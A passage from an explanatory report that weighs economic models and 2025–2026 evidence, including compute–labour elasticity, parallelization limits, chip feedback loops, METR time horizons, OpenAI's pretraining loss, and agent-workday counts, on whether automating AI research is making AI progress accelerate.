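| Exactly one | Lambda times labour's weight in research is greater than beta |
| Below one | Beta is below zero, so research gets easier as it advances |

Davidson and Houlden's simulation, described earlier, assumes an elasticity of exactly one. With an elasticity below one, extra labour soon adds almost nothing. An explosion would require ideas to get easier to find, and human researchers could then cause one without AI. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible.

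The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 company-years in all. Over that time, computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. If companies respond by buying far more computing per employee, the elasticity is high.

Whitfill and Wu got opposite results when they measured computing in two ways. When they used raw computing power, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing was 2.58, which means that each can easily replace the other. When they instead counted how many experiments the companies could run at close to the size of their largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers without running more experiments achieves nothing.

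An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to salaries, and a company buys six times as much computing per researcher. That is a strong response to the price change, with an elasticity of about 2.6. But if the company's largest model now takes ten times as much computing to train, an experiment at that size costs five times as much relative to salaries, and the company can run 40% fewer of them per researcher. That is a weak response to a fivefold price rise, with an elasticity of about 0.3.

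The data are too poor to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, their first estimate fell to 0.89, below the threshold. Both are co-authors of Cunningham's paper, which calls their findings inconclusive.

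An elasticity just below one could still allow a lot of acceleration before computing became the limit. If labour and computing start with equal weight and the elasticity is 0.5, unlimited labour on a fixed number of chips can at most double total research input. The maximum increase is 16-fold at 0.8 and about 500-fold at 0.9. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes a post by the research group Epoch AI that makes the same point. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, but noted that inputs in other parts of the economy often complement each other.

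The right way of counting depends largely on what researchers can learn from small experiments. Josephson identifies this as a crux of the debate about a software intelligence explosion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, this one-time advantage does not remove the bottleneck. To remove it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting how large models will perform from tests on small ones.

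Some improvements may only work at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only if a company has enough computing power for training to use it. With a fixed number of chips, capabilities would eventually stop rising, however good the algorithms became.

### How many agents can work at once

Even with enough chips, a larger workforce may not get more done. Ho and Whitfill pointed out that the economic model puts no limit on how much research can happen at once. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that there is a limit at any given time.

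One obstacle is what Trammell calls the serial depth of experiments. Each step of a training run starts from the result of the previous step, so extra chips let researchers run more experiments in parallel but don't make any one sequence of steps finish sooner. That takes better technology, such as faster chips. Researchers also can't run every possible experiment at once, because even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters were a single bit, there would be two to the power of ten trillion possible models.

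The other reason is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. They should be easier to coordinate than people, because a new copy starts with everything the others know and can read their code and logs. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. After that, the limit on how many can work together usefully has to keep rising, and raising it is itself a research problem.

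He calls the means of dividing and recombining work "parallelization technology", and gives Anthropic's software for teams of AI agents as an example. There are three cases:

| Improvement in parallelization technology | Result of automating research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the growth in research inputs | The economic model's result holds |
| Slower than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier | An explosion still happens, but more slowly |
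| Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth | Growth may be faster, but doesn't keep accelerating |

Chan and colleagues use a lambda of 1.40 and a beta of 1.01, which give an r of 1.39. In their model, each doubling of software doubles AI labour. But if the number of AI researchers who can usefully work at once rises by less than about 65% with each doubling of software, growth doesn't accelerate. An r above one is therefore not enough to predict an explosion on fixed inputs, though an r below one still rules one out.

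We can learn little about this ceiling from the historical record because, in Trammell's view, a shortage of researchers has usually constrained progress more. He proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Since every team would start from the same point, the comparison would separate the limits of working in parallel from the rising difficulty of research. It would also show the team size beyond which extra agents mostly duplicate work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

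Trammell does not conclude that the ceiling will prevent or even delay an explosion. AI could also speed up research by developing better judgement, which does not depend on the number of copies. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, which would reduce the shared blind spots described earlier.

### Better chips and more factories

A fixed supply of chips is a useful assumption for studying software, but AI could also help to improve and produce chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a feedback loop for each kind of progress and gives rough odds that it could sustain acceleration on its own:

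| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Odds | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, training data and the use of models | About three months to train a model | about 50% | about a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Does the research of chip designers and equipment makers | Many months to refit factories and print chips | about 65% | about a millionfold |
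| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories with robots, from mining onwards | Years to build a factory | about 80% | about a hundred-thousandfold with energy captured on Earth |

The feedback loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) bases its odds for software largely on Davidson and Houlden's range for r, which has a median of 1.2. For chip technology, history suggests an r of about 5 if all company spending counts as research effort. Forethought lowers this to 3 by assuming that thinking accounts for 60% of the effort, then doubles it because better chips also allow more capable models to be trained. It then reduces the estimate to about 4 because discoveries get harder to make. Forethought lowers it further, without giving a figure, because experts see fundamental limits to the current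 type of chip, but still expects r to be comfortably above one.

The argument about chip production is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so r is about one even without better technology. If the robots also improve their own design, r is higher. Scarcer raw materials would lower r, though innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

When several loops run at once, Forethought adds their values of r, because the gains from better software and from more or better chips multiply each other. A software loop with an r of 0.7 would fade on its own, but a chip loop with an r of 0.5 would bring the total to 1.2, enough for progress to accelerate. Forethought therefore puts the odds of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three loops. However, the loops could all be weak for the same reason, for instance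 if greater intelligence helps little with research.

These odds are judgements from a research note that Forethought calls rough, and the adjustments to r for chips are large guesses. The odds also leave out regulation and conflict, which matter more for factories than for software. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

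If software can't sustain acceleration alone, the explosion could still come later through industry. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes one scenario in which progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, because new factories take years to build, and eventually doubles effective compute within months or less. In another, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold, then slows until chips catch up.

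### Loops that strengthen each other

Research in one industry often helps another, and sales in both industries pay for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network of such links and finds that growth becomes faster than exponential if the combined technological and economic feedback loops are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

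For example, suppose a 1% rise in the level of software speeds up progress in software by 0.5% and in chips by 0.6%, and a 1% rise in the level of chip technology speeds up progress in chips by 0.5% and in software by 0.6%. Alone, each industry has a power p of 0.5 in the feedback equation, so its growth rate falls. But when both levels rise by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, so the pair has a power of 1.1 and its growth accelerates. If better chips did nothing for software, even a very strong effect of software on chips would not cause acceleration. In a larger network, the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects takes the place of p.

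The economic loops matter because they could make up for a weak software loop. Cunningham and colleagues apply the condition to AI and find that three parts must add up to more than one. The first, the loop through better algorithms, is roughly 0.6 in their calibration. The second comes from revenue that pays for training compute and data, and the third from revenue that pays for experiments and AI researchers. Together, these two would have to contribute more than 0.4, and nobody has estimated them yet.

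These loops still look weak in the economy as a whole. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The loop is easier to see inside the AI industry, where companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year and helps pay for chips. But investors still fund most of these companies' spending, so it depends as much on expected future sales as on what AI can do now.

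Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. It assumes that AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors, and it reaches a singularity within six years. The simulation does not predict when software research will be fully automated. It also extrapolates from trends that arose when AI did far less of the research.

Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent faster-than-exponential growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. This agrees with Tadepalli's capability condition, which the recent growth in time horizons seems to meet. But a task that AI has taken over can still require a month-long experiment. According to Trammell, economists' models have so far left out limits on how much research can happen in parallel.

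## Do the records of 2025 and 2026 show acceleration?

A record of AI progress supports faster-than-exponential growth only if the growth rate keeps rising and AI's own work keeps pushing it up. A single lasting jump in speed is not enough, because growth after the jump is exponential again, and neither is faster growth that a company buys with more chips or staff. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes both conditions in its definition of a software intelligence explosion. With the numbers of chips and human researchers fixed, every 1% rise in the level of AI must keep raising the growth rate by at least some minimum percentage. No leading company held its chips and staff fixed in 2025 or 2026, so the records from those years mix the effects of AI's work with those of larger budgets.

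### Time horizons

METR originally estimated that the time horizon of the best models doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. In early 2026 it updated its tests, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, puts the recent pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Anthropic's figure for the doubling time is roughly four months, according to The Decoder.

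The horizons that Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists for successive leading models seem to show the doubling time shrinking:

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

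The last row is very uncertain because METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The last doubling time would be about eight months, slower than the original trend, if the true horizon were 5 hours, and about six weeks if it were 66. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, so METR had little evidence for setting an upper limit. Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, has a horizon of at least 16 hours, which METR put at the upper end of what its tasks could measure, so the record is least precise for the models that would show a further speed-up.

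Even if the doubling time really fell from seven months to four, that could be a single change of slope rather than continuing acceleration. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of compute spending. Companies began by spending little on this kind of training, so for a while they could increase it much faster than their total budgets. Raising its share from 1% to 50% would be a one-time fiftyfold increase on top of the growth in the budget.

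In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus objects that the horizon requires a model to succeed only half the time, and only at software tasks. METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, which are much shorter but follow a curve of the same general shape. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests in a popular benchmark. These are good reasons to doubt that a 16-hour horizon means 16 hours of dependable work. They matter less for the growth rate, because if the unusable share of passing work stays at half from year to year, the doubling time doesn't change.

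Evidence from real work is scarcer. The November 2026 update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task at which they succeed 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate.

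The futurist Ramez Naam draws a less favourable conclusion from OpenAI's data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He writes that the length of task that the agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. Both readings can be correct if the agents' ability to attempt long tasks is improving faster than their reliability on short ones.

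### A curve that nearly fixes its own end date

One of the forecasts Naam criticizes is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025. In its timeline model, they gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes about 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a time T and each later one takes q times as long as the last, all of them together take

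$$T(1 + q + q^2 + \dots) = \frac{T}{1-q}$$

With q at 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling, which is 45 months if the first doubling takes four and a half months.

The blogger titotal objected in June 2025 that such a curve nearly fixes its own end date. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula at all. A model that could manage only tasks lasting a billionth of a second would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could manage an hour. The starting point has a small effect on when the curve reaches a finite target, such as a working year of 2,000 hours:

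| Starting horizon | Equal doublings of 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 49 months | 31 months |
| 1 minute | 76 months | 37 months |

Starting from a time horizon 60 times lower delays the exponential forecast by more than two years and the accelerating one by about six months. The accelerating forecast depends mainly on q, which sets how much shorter each doubling is than the last, and the forecasters had to assume its value. The horizon becomes infinite after 90 months if each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, and after 30 months if each takes 15% less. METR's data are too imprecise to show which value is right. A 10% reduction shortens a four-month doubling by 12 days, while the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans almost four doublings.

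In their reply, the forecasters accepted some of titotal's technical criticisms and revised the model, but they defended the shape of the curve. They argued that if AI ever matches skilled people at tasks of every length, its horizon will be infinite. Exponential growth can't reach infinity in a finite time, so the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. This is a reasonable argument that growth will eventually speed up, but it doesn't show that the speed-up has already begun, or that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. An infinite horizon also wouldn't mean infinite general ability.

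The group's later model, published in December 2025, ties the time horizon to effective compute and simulates how much AI speeds up the research that increases effective compute. Any acceleration in this model therefore has a cause that researchers can measure, rather than depending only on the date. The model initially predicted that coding would be automated later than the 2025 forecast had. A researcher at METR built a simpler version with eight parameters, which predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

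### The pretraining-loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. This record doesn't depend on how long tasks take people. The test text is OpenAI's own code, which it kept out of the training data. The measure is the loss, also called log-perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

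GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to solve important open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

OpenAI's published plot shows the loss falling much more steeply in 2026 than before. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead, because each tenfold increase in computing power removes the same fraction of the remaining distance between the loss and its floor. The absolute gains therefore shrink even when computing power grows at a steady exponential rate.

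The fall in loss in 2026 looks so steep partly because the loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Over the same period, the time horizon rose 90-fold, from four minutes to about six hours. Most of that progress came from reasoning and post-training, which the loss does not measure. Someone who looked only at the loss would have concluded that OpenAI was making almost no progress in 2024 and 2025, and would then have overestimated the change in 2026.

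The flat stretch may also have a technical cause. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, the same code contains fewer of them, and each one is harder to predict. With 10% fewer tokens, a model's loss would rise from 0.91 to 1.01 even if it predicted the code exactly as well as before. If OpenAI made no correction for this, the record understates progress after GPT-4 and makes the later fall look more sudden than it was. Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but considers it possible.

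Even a perfectly measured loss would be hard to convert into a growth rate, because nobody knows its floor, the lowest value it can reach. A fall from 0.80 to 0.76 covers a tenth of the remaining distance if the floor is 0.4, but a fifth if it is 0.6. OpenAI expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in ability near the floor.

OpenAI credits the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a smaller extent to automation. By that account, the record doesn't yet show AI driving its own improvement, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. Pachocki thinks many advances in pretraining could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027, as they did in mathematics once the models were good enough. He acknowledges, though, that deep learning research relies more on experiments than mathematics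 does.

Pachocki published the figures to support a proposal that companies agree to limit development based partly on this measure. He concedes that the loss does not correspond to any task people care about, and that it is hard to compare across companies because they train and test their models on different data. Microsoft's AI chief also says that companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The loss is therefore more useful for tracking one company's pretraining than for dating an acceleration in AI as a whole.

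### Agents inside the laboratories

AI companies have also begun to report how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's automation index measures the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude leads, with people supervising only at a high level. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Claude also plays some part in more than 90% of the work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

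OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent's running time. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's working time. By October, the figure had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, 11 times the May figure, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

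These increases are very fast, but they are in an input to research. Li and colleagues point out that agent-workdays don't measure effective research labour, let alone the returns to it. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds as much to the count as one that finds a better training method. The work also varies widely in difficulty. OpenAI's agents succeed without help in 79% of requests to monitor training runs, but in only 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run its models. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

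Automating a large share of the work doesn't necessarily make research much faster. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, since the work it leads still takes time and supervision.

Even a good measure of labour would not be enough to show that progress is accelerating. In the economic model described earlier, steady exponential progress already needs exponentially growing labour, so a rapidly rising count of agent-workdays is compatible with a constant growth rate. If an agent-workday were worth as much as a researcher's day, the rise from about 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays would have increased total labour per researcher about 4.5-fold. Progress would then become 1.6 times as fast if it rises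 as labour to the power 0.3, as it roughly does in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, or eight times as fast if the exponent is 1.40, the value of lambda that Chan and colleagues use.

Researchers' reports of their own productivity vary just as much. METR cites estimates of about fourfold from Anthropic and about twofold from a study of its own, and both estimates come with caveats. Anthropic also said that its staff were merging eight times as many lines of code, but it is hard to infer research progress from lines of code. OpenAI took more care with its question, asking 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents gets as much done as the whole team without them, the agents make each person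 about 1.7 times as productive. That is a large gain, but far smaller than the growth in running time.

The agents' contribution to ideas may matter more than either figure. OpenAI's pretraining researchers said that people came up with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said that a person had the main idea, but that it only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. These are a few anecdotes from one team, but they concern coming up with ideas, which many of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues had expected to be the hardest part of research for AI.

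### Growth in the capability index

To find out whether AI's work is speeding up progress, one has to measure the output. The broadest record available is the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score mentioned earlier. Epoch AI gives these scores for some of the leading models:

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
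| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 |

Splitting this record at GPT-5 Pro, in October, gives growth of about 11 points a year before the split and about 20 after it. Splitting it at GPT-5, two months earlier, gives about 15 points a year on both sides, which shows no acceleration. The intervals around individual scores are typically several points wide, so a few models over one year can support either conclusion. Progress can also look faster than it is when companies release models more often, and Epoch AI guards against this in its own test for acceleration.

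OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates the trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, over a period when the use of agents grew many times over. The comparison is imperfect because the two periods overlap and most of OpenAI's period came before the surge in agent use.

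The best evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. METR investigated the company's research for 11 weeks with access to internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR published its report on 5 November 2026, and The Indian Express summarises it in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. On Anthropic's version of the index, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it attributes most of it to AI.

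Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR roughly estimates AI's share at 80%. On that estimate, AI's help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. This is much closer to the required evidence than time horizons or agent-workdays are, because it measures a change in the growth rate and links that change to AI's work.

It still has serious weaknesses. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal by arguing that the details could show other developers how to go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and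 that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR gives a wider range for the current pace, from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

Excluding training compute as a cause does not exclude the computing power used to run AI agents. A company that runs 11 times as many agents needs more of it, even if its training runs grow on schedule. Some of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI may therefore depend on a growing supply of chips, and that part would not continue in a software intelligence explosion, where the supply of chips is fixed.

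A pace of 1.9 times also doesn't show whether the growth rate is still rising. Suppose index points follow the logarithm of A, and the accelerating curve from Chan and colleagues' calibration began in October 2025. Over the first 12 months, progress would average about 1.8 times its starting pace, reaching about 3.6 times that pace by the end. A single jump to 1.8 times in October 2025, with no further acceleration, would give the same average. Distinguishing the two requires data on how the pace changed within the year.

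Most of the evidence on acceleration comes from unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi concedes that the public models alone could support a single step up at Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress before or after it, but he argues that the internal models rule this out. METR's data include three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. With them, the estimated acceleration is 1.9 times, compared with 1.7 times in an earlier Anthropic document. The increase comes from adding data, so it doesn't measure how much progress sped up between the two publications. Three models are also very few for establishing a trend, especially when the public can't see their scores.

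METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that conclusion, because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation. McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but says it is hard to tell exactly how much.

### How much data a test needs

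Li and colleagues calculate how soon anyone could tell acceleration from steady growth under ideal conditions. They use the random version of the economic model, in which each improvement multiplies A by the same factor. The average wait for the next improvement stays constant if growth is steady, but shrinks by a fixed percentage after each improvement if growth is accelerating.

The observer sees every improvement and knows exactly when it arrived. The observer also knows the starting pace, when the acceleration would have begun and how strong it would be, and has only to decide whether it is happening. When each improvement has a small effect, the number needed is approximately

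$$n \approx \left(\frac{12z^2}{\ell^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

Here ℓ is the rise in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each improvement, and z is 1.645 if the observer accepts a 5% chance of error in either direction. With the calibration of Chan and colleagues, a 1% improvement makes later ones arrive about 0.39% faster. The results depend heavily on whether progress comes in small steps or large ones:

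| When the observer can decide | Progress in 1% improvements | Progress in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements needed | about 130 | 9 |
| Rise in A by then | 3.6-fold | 512-fold |
| Pace of progress (start = 1) | 1.7 | 11 |
| Average time since the start | 6.6 months | 17.3 months |
| Average time left before the singularity | 10 months | 1.7 months |

The waits between improvements are almost the same at first whether growth is steady or accelerating, so early improvements provide very little evidence of which is happening. With steady growth, 130 improvements of 1% would take 8.4 months on average, less than two months longer than with acceleration, and chance typically shifts that total by about three weeks. Doublings are much rarer than 1% improvements, so random variation in each wait matters much more, and an observer who relies on them can't be sure whether growth is accelerating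 until most of the time has passed.

Because the evidence grows with the cube of the number of improvements, halving the effect of each one raises the number needed to detect the acceleration by only about 59%, from roughly 130 to 205. But if the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of improvements is enough to detect it reliably.

Real observers have none of these advantages. They don't know the starting pace, as METR's doubts about the years before October 2025 show, or when an acceleration would have begun. Repeating the test after every new model also raises the chance of a false alarm.

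Even counting improvements is difficult. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that one of its models had written. The manuscripts formed 372 families of related results, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error. The number of new ideas in that release could be 719, 372 or much smaller. AI companies publish even less about improvements to their own models.

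The ideal observer could still decide too late, because the government in the earlier example needed 12 months to prepare and the test leaves about 10 at best.
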